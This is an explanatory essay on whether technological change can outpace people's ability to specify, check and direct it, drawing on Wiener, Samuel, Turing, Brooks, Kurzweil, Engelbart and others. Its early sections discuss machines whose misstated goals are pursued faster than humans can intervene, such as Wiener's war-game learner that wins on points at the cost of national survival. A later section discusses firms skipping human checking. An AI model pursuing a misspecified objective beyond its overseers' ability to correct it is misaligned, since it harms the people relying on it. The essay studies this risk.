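# Whether technological change can outpace human capacity to specify and direct it

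## What the question asks and how it was first argued

Philosophers of technology, economists and computer scientists ask whether technological change can outpace human capacity to specify and direct it. Specifying work means stating what is wanted precisely enough for another person or a machine to carry it out. Directing it means choosing its goals and keeping the power to correct, slow or stop it. Some writers hold that technology advances only as fast as people can say what they want, design it, check it and put it to use. Others hold that technical change accelerates on its own, or that machines will take over the designing, so that human capacity no longer limits the pace. The debate often conflates whether human capacity limits the growth of technology with whether people would still be in charge of technology that had grown past that limit.

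### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He lectured on automation in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was an early and unusually direct treatment of the question. It argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore step in and change its course whenever they like.

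Wiener granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he objected that this may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its task. Their criticism would then come too late to prevent anything. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but reacts too late to avoid it. People can be too slow in this way even when the machine is no cleverer than they are. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

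Correcting a machine also takes information. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no feedback about his body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch cannot prevent harm if he does not learn in time that he should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that trains for nuclear war on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

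The harm he warned of requires both a badly stated purpose and a machine that finishes before anyone can step in. If the machine is slow, its owner can usually correct a bad instruction in time.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, answered Wiener that September with a "Refutation". Wiener's main example was IBM's work on machines that learned to play checkers, and Samuel had written such a program. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his central argument that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, an unsympathetic account of Wiener, quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle. Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions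 that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

Much of this is compatible with what Wiener feared. The bottle factory fits Samuel's description exactly. The owner asked for maximum output, every later step followed from that request, and the machine had no will of its own, yet the owner still went bankrupt. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener mostly about whether people can change them in time. Even when an aim can be traced back to a person, that person may not have foreseen it or may no longer be able to withdraw it.

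Wiener and Samuel did contradict each other on one point, whether an intelligent machine could disobey. Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, but his only support was an analogy to the clever Greek slave who must often have dominated his Roman master. Samuel denied that a machine has a will of its own with which to disobey. A checkers program that beats its author is still doing what it was designed to do, which is to win at checkers.

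Samuel's own experiments were the best evidence available to either man. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up weighted terms, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. For the learning trials, Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of terms that might matter, some of them redundant, but not their correct weights or even their signs. After eight or ten hours of machine time (Wiener gave ten to twenty), such a program could play better than the person who wrote it. But Samuel wrote that the experimenter has to fix the sign of the term for piece advantage, because it is part of the definition of the task. With that sign reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and learning only makes it better at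 doing so. Samuel could therefore point out that a person still set the program's goal, and Wiener that the program could soon outplay its author.

Neither man gave up his position afterwards. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener told U.S. News & World Report (1964) that one future kind of computer should frighten people if they applied it without understanding, but could be a very valuable tool if they applied it with understanding. After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) conceded that computers had gone far beyond what Wiener expected in the early 1950s, but still judged his fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without the disaster support Samuel's view of the machines of those decades. They are weaker evidence against a warning about machines that nobody can interrupt, because by Samuel's own account computers had been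 used mainly to store and process information, and people can usually stop and redo that sort of work.

### Lovelace and Turing

The idea behind Samuel's maxim was more than a century old. Turing (1950), the paper in which Alan Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence, quotes Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

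Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him, because he seldom worked out in full what they would do. Anyone who thinks a machine cannot surprise its programmer must assume that people who know a fact immediately know everything that follows from it. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Although a person had specified every step of the program, an onlooker could not tell what it would do next. This refutes the strong reading of Lovelace's remark, that people must know in advance whatever a machine produces, but not the weaker reading Samuel later defended, that the aims, at least, are human.

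In the same paper, Turing estimated how long it would take to write a program that could pass his test. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 comes to 1.1 billion). "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he remarked, and proposed writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it. Nine years later, Samuel gave a similar reason for his checkers work. He argued that spelling out a method in exact detail is slow and expensive, and that a machine that learns from experience should remove much of the need for it. Both men thought the need for human specification was a real limit on what computers could do, and that the solution was to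 specify less.

### Two claims and four tasks

This early argument led to two separate claims. The bound claim is that technology cannot keep growing faster than people's capacity to specify, design, check and use it. The overrun claim is that technology can grow faster than that capacity, leaving people unable to direct it. A person can hold both claims, either or neither, even though they sound like opposites.

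Wiener's bottle factory is a case where both hold. Customers will buy only so many bottles, so human use limits how far the business can grow, and production eventually has to stop. But the words "for long" in the bound claim allow a gap of six months, which was long enough to ruin the owner.

Someone who accepts only the bound claim thinks that every advance has to wait for people at some step, and that this keeps them in control. Someone who accepts only the overrun claim thinks machines can take over all those steps, and that people would then lose control. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, traces the worry about overrun to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of machines improving themselves rapidly, and the worry about a badly stated purpose to Wiener. Someone who rejects both claims thinks machines may come to do far more designing than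 people could follow, while people go on choosing the ends. Samuel's maxim can sound like the bound claim, but his reply to Wiener fits this third view better, because he had spent years handing part of the design of a program over to the program.

If human capacity includes everything people achieve with their tools, technology can never exceed it, and the bound claim is true by definition. The claim is testable only if "capacity" means something people supply themselves, such as hours of attention or the amount of new work a person can judge in a day.

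The human capacity to specify and direct technological change also consists of several abilities, and a machine can take over one while leaving the others unchanged. Samuel's program helps distinguish them.

- **Specifying** was fixing the rules, the goal and the sign of the piece term. Stating a wish exactly does not make it a good one: *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose, points out that people's intentions may be irrational or misinformed even when they express them clearly.
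- **Designing** was settling how much each feature of a position should count. The program took over much of this.
- **Checking**, or verification, means finding out whether a result is what someone wanted and does no hidden harm. Samuel chose checkers partly because people already knew enough about the game to test the program's progress against. Wiener doubted that checking would stay so easy, since automatic programming takes from the designer's mind an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.
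- **Using** hardly arises with a board game. It arose with the automatic factory, which Samuel in 1981 described as still not fully realised. He blamed the trouble of connecting computers to the physical world, and in particular how poorly people had understood the part that vision plays in even menial factory work.

Most of the later disagreement is about which of these tasks machines can take over, and how soon. Wiener's essay is mainly relevant to checking, and Turing's calculation to specifying and designing.

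### Three ways to grow

Claims about pace also depend on whether the writer has in mind growth that dies out or growth that sustains itself. Turing illustrated the difference with an atomic pile. He wrote that an idea entering most minds is like a neutron entering a pile below critical size, where it causes a disturbance that fades. In a larger pile, the disturbance keeps growing. If each idea prompts half a further idea on average, one idea leads to a total of two, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each prompts two, the successive generations number 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

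That second series is exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same proportion in every period. Logistic growth starts the same way but slows as the quantity nears a ceiling, as when a new product runs out of new buyers. In hyperbolic growth the proportional growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table, all three start at 1. The exponential curve doubles at every step, the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and the hyperbolic curve follows the formula 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of steps.

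| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Logistic | 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 60 | 204 | 506 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | no finite value |

Up to the fourth step, the exponential and logistic rows are almost the same. Logistic growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 16 out of 1,000 that share is 1.6 per cent, so growth is 1.6 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. An observer can therefore learn very little from a run of steady doublings about whether a ceiling exists or how high it is. The two curves differ clearly only once the logistic one is well on its way to its ceiling.

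The hyperbolic row shows the least growth for most of its length. Its first doubling takes five steps and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten steps. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before its end date, and the formula doesn't predict what happens then. In the inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the rate of growth also rises over time.

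None of these curves supports only one of the claims. If human capacity were fixed, the bound claim would predict something like the logistic curve. But capacity can rise as populations grow and people train, so technology could grow exponentially for a long time without outrunning it. The overrun claim does not require hyperbolic growth, since exponential growth is enough if capacity grows more slowly. Suppose technical output and the amount people can check both start at 1, and at each step output doubles while the amount people can check rises by 1. After ten steps, there are 1,024 units of output and people can check 11.

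### When only part of the work speeds up

Machines rarely speed up every part of a job equally. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the effect on the whole. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let a share p of it go s times faster. The share that nobody has sped up still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s, so the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

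If machines speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit, then p is 0.9, the term p/s approaches zero, and the whole job approaches a limit of 1/0.1 = 10 times its original speed, provided the last tenth takes as long as before. If they make four-fifths of the work ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Making that four-fifths a hundred times faster raises the factor only to about 4.8, and the limit is 5. A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed of the whole job in this way, however fast the other steps become.

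In these terms, the bound claim is that some human share of the work always remains, while its opponents argue that p can reach 1. The formula cannot settle which side is right. It takes p as given, and it assumes that the steps follow one another and that the job stays the same, whereas people often rearrange a job once part of it takes much less effort.

A firm can also drop a step. Suppose a job takes eight days of design work, which a machine can do ten times faster, and two days of checking by a person. With the machine, the job takes 2.8 days instead of ten. If the firm also skips the checking, the job takes 0.8 days, 12.5 times faster than at the start, but nobody has confirmed that the result is what the customer wanted.

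## The case that human design and use set the pace

The bound claim holds only if some part of technical work stays slow however good the tools become, and only if people do that part. Engineers, economists and critics of technology have proposed several candidates since the 1980s, from deciding what a program should do to getting an organisation to use it. Most of these writers dealt with one field and did not try to defend the claim in general, so a general case has to combine their arguments.

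### Deciding what to build

The best-known candidate comes from software engineering. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Frederick Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would, within ten years, bring a tenfold improvement in programmers' productivity or in the reliability or simplicity of their programs. Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wanted to explain why software costs were not falling as hardware costs were.

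Brooks borrowed from Aristotle the distinction between essential and accidental difficulties. The essential difficulties of software are inherent in the data a program holds, how they relate to one another, and what the program does with them. The accidental difficulties come from the way people produce software at a given time, with awkward languages, slow machines and too little memory. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, eliminating accidental work would bring a tenfold gain in productivity only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of the effort. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, in which case eliminating all the rest would less than double productivity.

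In his account, the big gains of the past had all come from reducing accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which spare programmers from dealing with registers and disks, had raised productivity at least fivefold. Time-sharing let programmers see results before they forgot what they had been thinking, but cutting response times below about a tenth of a second brings no further benefit, because people do not notice shorter delays. Each gain of this kind also leaves less accidental work to remove. Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of them essential. A language that removes 80 accidental days makes the work five times faster. Even a perfect tool could then only double the speed again, by removing the ten accidental days that remain.

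Brooks thought the essential work was hard for reasons that better tools do not affect. Making a program larger means adding different parts, rather than more copies of the same ones, and the parts interact. The program must fit the arbitrary rules of institutions and other systems, and keep changing because its users, the law and the machines around it change. No one can draw it the way an architect draws a floor plan.

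Brooks argued that the hardest step in building software is deciding exactly what to build, because "the clients do not know what they want". He said they cannot specify a modern program completely and correctly before they have tried some versions of it, even with engineers' help. He recommended giving them rough prototypes and then growing the program piece by piece. Mathematical proof does not remove the need to decide what to build, because it can only establish that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong.

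He also considered whether artificial intelligence might remove the limit. People had anticipated "automatic programming", in which a machine writes a program from a statement of the problem, for almost forty years. Brooks agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that in most cases a person still had to specify the method of solution. The exceptions were jobs such as sorting, where a few numbers describe the problem and there are many known methods, with explicit rules for choosing among them. Brooks found it hard to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software. Language models now write working programs from plain-language requests for a much wider range of problems, so this part of his argument now looks weak. His point about clients does not depend on it, because a person who asks a machine for a program may still not know what to ask for.

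Brooks offered all this as an experienced engineer's judgement. He did not measure how programmers divided their time, and without that measurement no one can tell whether the nine-tenths condition is met. His prediction is also more modest than the bound claim. He expected many improvements together to yield a tenfold gain, and he pointed out that when n customers use copies of one program, they effectively multiply its developers' productivity by n.

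Reuse of that kind depends on people adjusting their wishes. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer would pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program, and studies found that firms would not use standard packages because their requirements were too specialised. By the 1980s firms were buying $50,000 machines, could not afford custom software, and changed their payroll procedures to suit the packages. Their needs had, if anything, become more diverse. Specifying software took less effort because customers settled for something close to what they wanted.

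### Faster hardware and slow software

When Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, wrote *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), hardware was roughly doubling in speed for a given cost every year and a half. He attacked the expectation that this trend would soon produce machines able to design their own successors, objecting that people had not learned to write much better software as their computers got faster.

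Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. It had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but it had to run overnight on a new laptop that was faster in every respect. Part of the reason is that the work in many computing tasks grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other does about four times the work when the number of files doubles, so a machine twice as fast still takes twice as long. The capacity of disks had also grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them, which added to the delay. Software is also what Lanier calls brittle, meaning that it breaks before it bends. As a program grows, it contains more old code, and programmers spend more time on small incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote for different purposes.

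One laptop is weak evidence, and the new laptop presumably held far more files, so it was doing more work overnight than the old one did in an hour. Lanier admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. The example does support the limited conclusion that people can't infer much about a whole system's performance from a steep trend in one component.

Lanier suspected a more general trade-off between how fast a thing can change and how much. Germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected almost everyone alive to be occupied with maintenance, on what he called "a planet of helpdesks". In biology, he predicted that tired researchers would keep moving data between incompatible databases. His *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) addresses the wider disagreement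 over Lanier's claim that fundamental intellectual achievement is not inexorably speeding up.

### More ideas than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. He concluded that economic growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn an abundance of possible ones into usable form.

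A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which one pair in every hundred yields a useful new idea. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and these yield another 61. The middle column of the table continues this calculation, and the right-hand column repeats it on the assumption that people can test no more than 5,000 pairs in a round.

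| Round | Ideas if people test every pair | Ideas if people test at most 5,000 pairs a round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 2 | 210 | 199 |
| 3 | 319 | 249 |
| 4 | 607 | 299 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 349 |
| 6 | 18,889 | 399 |

The middle column looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and then grows much faster. Reaching its last figure means testing about 1.7 million pairs in a single round. With the limit in place, the stock grows by only 50 ideas a round, and more than 49,000 untested pairs remain at the end. From then on, the number of possible pairs hardly affects the flow of new ideas. If people can test 5 per cent more pairs each round, that flow grows by 5 per cent a round. The limit matters even more for larger combinations. The same hundred ideas form 161,700 groups of three, and each further idea doubles the total number of groups of all sizes. If the stock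 of ideas grows exponentially, that total grows faster than any exponential, so an exponentially growing capacity to test the groups must fall behind.

This fits the fairly steady growth of rich economies, but a later model produces the same growth in a different way. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), Charles I. Jones assumes that the number of possible combinations explodes but that very good ones are very rare. Suppose each slightly better recipe requires ten times as many total attempts as the one before. Then 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts bring one, two and three improvements, so explosive growth in attempts produces steady progress. Exponential growth therefore doesn't prove that people have run short of capacity to process ideas. It might instead reflect the rarity of good combinations, which would slow any inventor.

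Direct evidence about recombination is recent and, according to *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025), scarce. Teng studied the pharmaceutical industry because it is easy there to tell a newly discovered building block from a product that assembles known ones. He found that recombination makes up a substantial and rising share of drug innovation, while new building blocks are more valuable. This supports Weitzman's account of where new products come from, but it doesn't show whether people's capacity to process them sets the limit.

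### Learning what is already known

People have to learn ideas before they can combine them. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors must either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or master a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues. The microprocessor illustrates the second response. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and probably only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, did.

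Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories he examined. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which Jones interpreted as a rise in specialisation of about 6 per cent per decade.

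The age figure has the weakest basis. Patents do not give inventors' dates of birth, so Jones searched a public-records website by name and postcode and found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. The matched inventors were not a random sample. He also left out anyone older than 35 at their first recorded patent, because they might have had earlier patents outside his data. The specialisation figure covers only inventors who applied for their next patent within three years.

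He then compared fields, measuring the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, and their inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Cheaper communication could explain why teams grew over time, but not so easily why they are larger in fields where there is more to know.

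Age at first invention did not follow the pattern. The average was 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology. This fits poorly with the simple version of the theory, in which people in harder fields should study for longer. Jones argues that people choose careers partly for the income. If one field required many more years of study for the same reward, newcomers would avoid it until the rewards evened out. Inventors in different fields therefore study for about the same length of time, and those in harder fields learn a narrower part of their field.

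The burden slows growth but does not necessarily stop it. In the model, each inventor contributes less over time, but a growing population can make up for the decline by supplying more inventors. Jones offers the burden as one reason why productivity growth did not accelerate in the twentieth century even though research effort expanded enormously.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to artificial intelligence in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They were answering Kurzweil's forecast that machines more intelligent than people would bring about a "singularity" by 2045. Their central idea, quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, is that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they typically need more specialised knowledge to describe it and must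 keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. They called this the complexity brake and expected it to slow research on human thought in particular.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument that human-level machines need software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up massively, which the complexity brake makes unlikely.

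Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer, later made the argument with an analogy from astronomy. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), he pointed out that while rockets carried instruments past the edge of the solar system, astronomers discovered billions of galaxies, so the distance left to cover grew faster than the distance travelled. Similarly, engineers could nearly fit as many transistors on a chip as a brain has neurons, but neuroscientists had found that a single neuron handles information in far more complicated ways than a transistor does.

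Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. His main technical objection was that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that produces it. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, roughly half of it concerning the brain, which is less than many software systems contain. Much of the brain's apparent complexity would then come from repeating a few basic patterns.

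This is a fair answer to the suggestion that every circuit in the brain has its own separate design, but it gives weaker support to the idea that scientists will soon understand the result. A short description can produce behaviour that is very hard to work out, as Turing's small program on the Manchester computer did.

Another reply is that people can build systems without understanding them. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they cannot explain. Allen and Greaves had already included duplicating the brain among their three routes. But engineers have since made the most progress by training large networks on text and other data, without starting from a theory or a scan of the brain. The training produces abilities that nobody programmed. Samuel's checkers program had done the same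 on a small scale when it found weights he had not supplied. Loeb himself expected networks of crude, 1950s-style artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience more than it slows machine intelligence.

### Experiments and adoption

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism* (2008) that machines far more intelligent than people would still not bring sudden progress in science and medicine. He used "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems in these fields by thought alone. No mind could work out how human cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary facts are not in it. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments take time. A trial that measures how many patients are still alive after five years takes five years, however intelligent the drug's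 designer is.

Simulation can save some of this time. A simulated body can run faster than a real one if it leaves things out, but researchers need experiments to learn what they can safely omit. A more intelligent researcher could also choose experiments better and so need fewer of them. Kelly's argument shows that research time cannot fall to zero, but not whether it might fall by half or by a factor of fifty.

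The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest recent version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished three things: advances in AI methods, such as a more capable model; the development of applications that use those methods; and adoption, when people and organisations change what they do. Each has its own limits. A new model can score well on a test of legal knowledge, but the test does not measure most of what a lawyer does, and somebody has to build a product that does that work reliably. Law firms and courts must then change their routines, rules and divisions of responsibility before the product makes much difference.

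These stages also depend on one another. Developers of self-driving cars learn about rare and dangerous situations by putting cars on real roads, but they cannot responsibly put many there until the cars are fairly safe. They therefore expand in steps, each providing the experience needed for the next. More computing power shortens some of the work between steps, but it does not replace the driving. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this pattern to be typical of uses in which mistakes have serious consequences, and expected the economic effects of AI to spread over decades.

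Their argument is compatible with rapid progress in methods. A laboratory could double the abilities of its models every few months while hospitals changed their procedures once every few years. Their prediction is weaker where a new product needs little reorganisation and mistakes do little harm, as when a programmer starts using a tool that suggests code. It is also weaker for AI that AI companies use in their own research, because the developer and the user are the same organisation.

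### Whether the slow step has to be human

Together, these arguments make it very likely that some step will limit the pace of technological change at any given time. Human capacity sets that pace only if people have to perform the limiting step, and that claim needs a separate argument.

Kelly's argument counts against an instantaneous leap in technology, but it does not show that human design and use set the pace. A cell culture grows no faster for a robot than for a graduate student, so the physical world would still limit machines that designed, ran and interpreted every experiment. That limit would hold even if people had no part in the work and no longer directed it.

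Lanier left open whether software is unwieldy because of human error or because of something in the nature of software. He wrote that if there was anything to the predictions of Kurzweil and others, no question mattered more for the future of mankind. Some of the failings he described, such as saving time now by making more work for later programmers, might arise with non-human programmers too. But he thought people had to write the first program capable of improving itself, and he saw no evidence that programmers in 2000 could do it.

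Both economists assume that innovation requires people. Weitzman wrote of "our ability" to process ideas, but his reasoning is the same if machines do the processing. In the example above, machines that tested 50,000 pairs a round would raise the limit tenfold, but there would still be a limit. Benjamin Jones states that innovators are a necessary input to any innovation. His mechanism depends on their being human, because it starts from the fact that people are born knowing little and learn at a limited rate. He contrasts a person's knowledge with physical goods, which one owner can easily transfer to another. A trained computer program resembles physical goods in this respect, because once it has been trained in a field, its owner can make a thousand copies without training each one.

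Allen and Greaves argue that human scientists would have to understand the mind, or find a way around understanding it, before machines could match people. Their argument covers the period before such machines exist. After that, machines could take over the research. Complexity might slow them too, but it would no longer be a limit on human capacity.

Brooks gives the best reason for thinking that choosing what to build is a step that belongs to people. If clients discover what they want by trying things out, their reactions are irreplaceable however skilled the builder is, because whether a program satisfies a client depends partly on the client. A machine might guess a client's preferences well enough to need fewer trials, but it would still need the client to confirm the guess. This reasoning does not extend to design, where Brooks assumed that designers would be human and urged firms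 to find and train great ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most direct argument for a continuing human role. They predicted that more and more jobs would consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising the results, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be commercially worthwhile and because governments can require human control where the market does not. Both reasons depend on what firms and governments choose to do. If supervision costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and no law requires it, a firm can skip it, as the firm in the earlier example skipped its checking.

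## The case that change accelerates and people keep up

Brooks, Lanier and others who think people slow technology down mostly treat human capacity as slow to change. Others argue that this capacity grows along with technology, because people use each new tool to think, design and check faster. Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known account of why technology speeds up. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had already worked out in the early 1960s how people might speed up with it.

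### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), set out the reasoning in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and expanded on it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The reasoning starts from feedback, in which engineers use the products of one stage to make the next. His example in *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary selection of his essays, is computer design. The first designers drew their machines on paper, while later ones had computers that worked out many of the details of the next generation. As a technology improves, people also spend more on improving it.

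The 2001 essay turns this into a small model of computing. Kurzweil assumes that the computing power a fixed sum buys is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially and speeds up learning in the same proportion, the percentage growth rate rises exponentially too, which he calls double exponential growth. His printed solution has a small error that makes the growth rate rise only linearly, but his assumptions do lead to double exponential growth.

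That result depends on his assumption that learning is exactly proportional to computing power. Suppose instead that doubling computing power made people learn only 41 per cent faster, because new ideas were getting harder to find. Knowledge would then grow roughly with the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would keep falling. The model therefore shows how acceleration could happen, but finding out whether it does requires looking at the historical record.

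Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls these technologies "paradigms". Each followed an S-shaped logistic curve, and by the time it levelled off, the next was usually already in use in some niche. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil expected engineers to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 and to build circuits in three dimensions instead.

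He also disputed the complaint that software lags behind. By his figures, speech-recognition software cost $5,000 in 1985 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By 2000 it cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could recognize continuous speech. His example is a single product from his own line of business, in an area where even Lanier admitted progress.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

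Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first yields 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, and all ten add up to 20,460. The same method explains his remark that a century of progress would take only 25 years, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third. This method overstates progress because the rate reaches each value only at the end of the decade. With smooth doubling, the century's total is about 14,800 years.

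The same calculation run backwards puts the twentieth century at 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or about 20 years of progress at the rate reached by its end. *Reinventing humanity*, a later statement of his argument, gives this figure, while the 2001 essay gives 25. His claim that the present century will see about a thousand times as much technical change as the last comes from dividing 20,000 by 20.

Kurzweil's arithmetic is less doubtful than his unit of progress. His figure of 20,000 years assumes a rate of progress that doubles every decade, which is growth of about 7 per cent a year. Computing power was doubling every year, so the figure cannot come from the computing chart. He relies instead on how long major changes took, from tens of thousands of years for fire and the wheel to a century or two by the year 1000 and a few years for the World Wide Web. In his theory "order" accumulates, by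 which he means information that fits a purpose. He gives no general way to measure order, and he admits that the key to any evolutionary process is defining the problem. The purpose in biology is survival, but people have to supply one for technology, so even an accelerating process depends on somebody's idea of what would be an improvement.

### Tools for thinking

Engelbart (1962) began *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, with the worry that human problems were growing in complexity even faster than population and output. He proposed to raise people's ability to deal with these problems. He thought intelligence was unlikely to limit a person's effectiveness, because people work through language, artefacts, methods and training, all of which they can improve.

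One improvement can set off others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied passages from old drafts. Its owner could put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them quickly. That would let them handle more complicated arguments and keep files that used to be too much trouble. Amdahl's law would leave out most of that benefit because it assumes a fixed task, and here the task changes.

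His main example was an architect at a large screen. The computer, his "clerk", draws the excavation as he specifies it and shows him the building from the road above. It calculates that one window will reflect glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and it traces the future occupants' daily movements to find where they would get in each other's way. The architect still decides what to build. The machine helps him check the design as well as draw it, because a tool that sped up only the drawing would leave him with more designs than he could check.

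Engelbart advised researchers to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to obtain the next, starting with aids to computer programming. This is the feedback loop Kurzweil describes, except that people remain part of it. Engelbart saw no particular reason why intellectual effectiveness should not improve as much as personal travel had since the days of horses and sailing ships. But he called his framework rudimentary, illustrated it with fiction, and said that only experiments could show how well such a system worked.

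### Layers of abstraction

Programming languages also increase what one person can direct, because a programmer can write a statement without thinking about the levels beneath it. Engelbart described these levels for a statement in ALGOL or COBOL, two early high-level languages. The statement sets off several smaller functions, each made up of basic machine commands. The commands are carried out by hardware units, which consist of logic circuits built from transistors.

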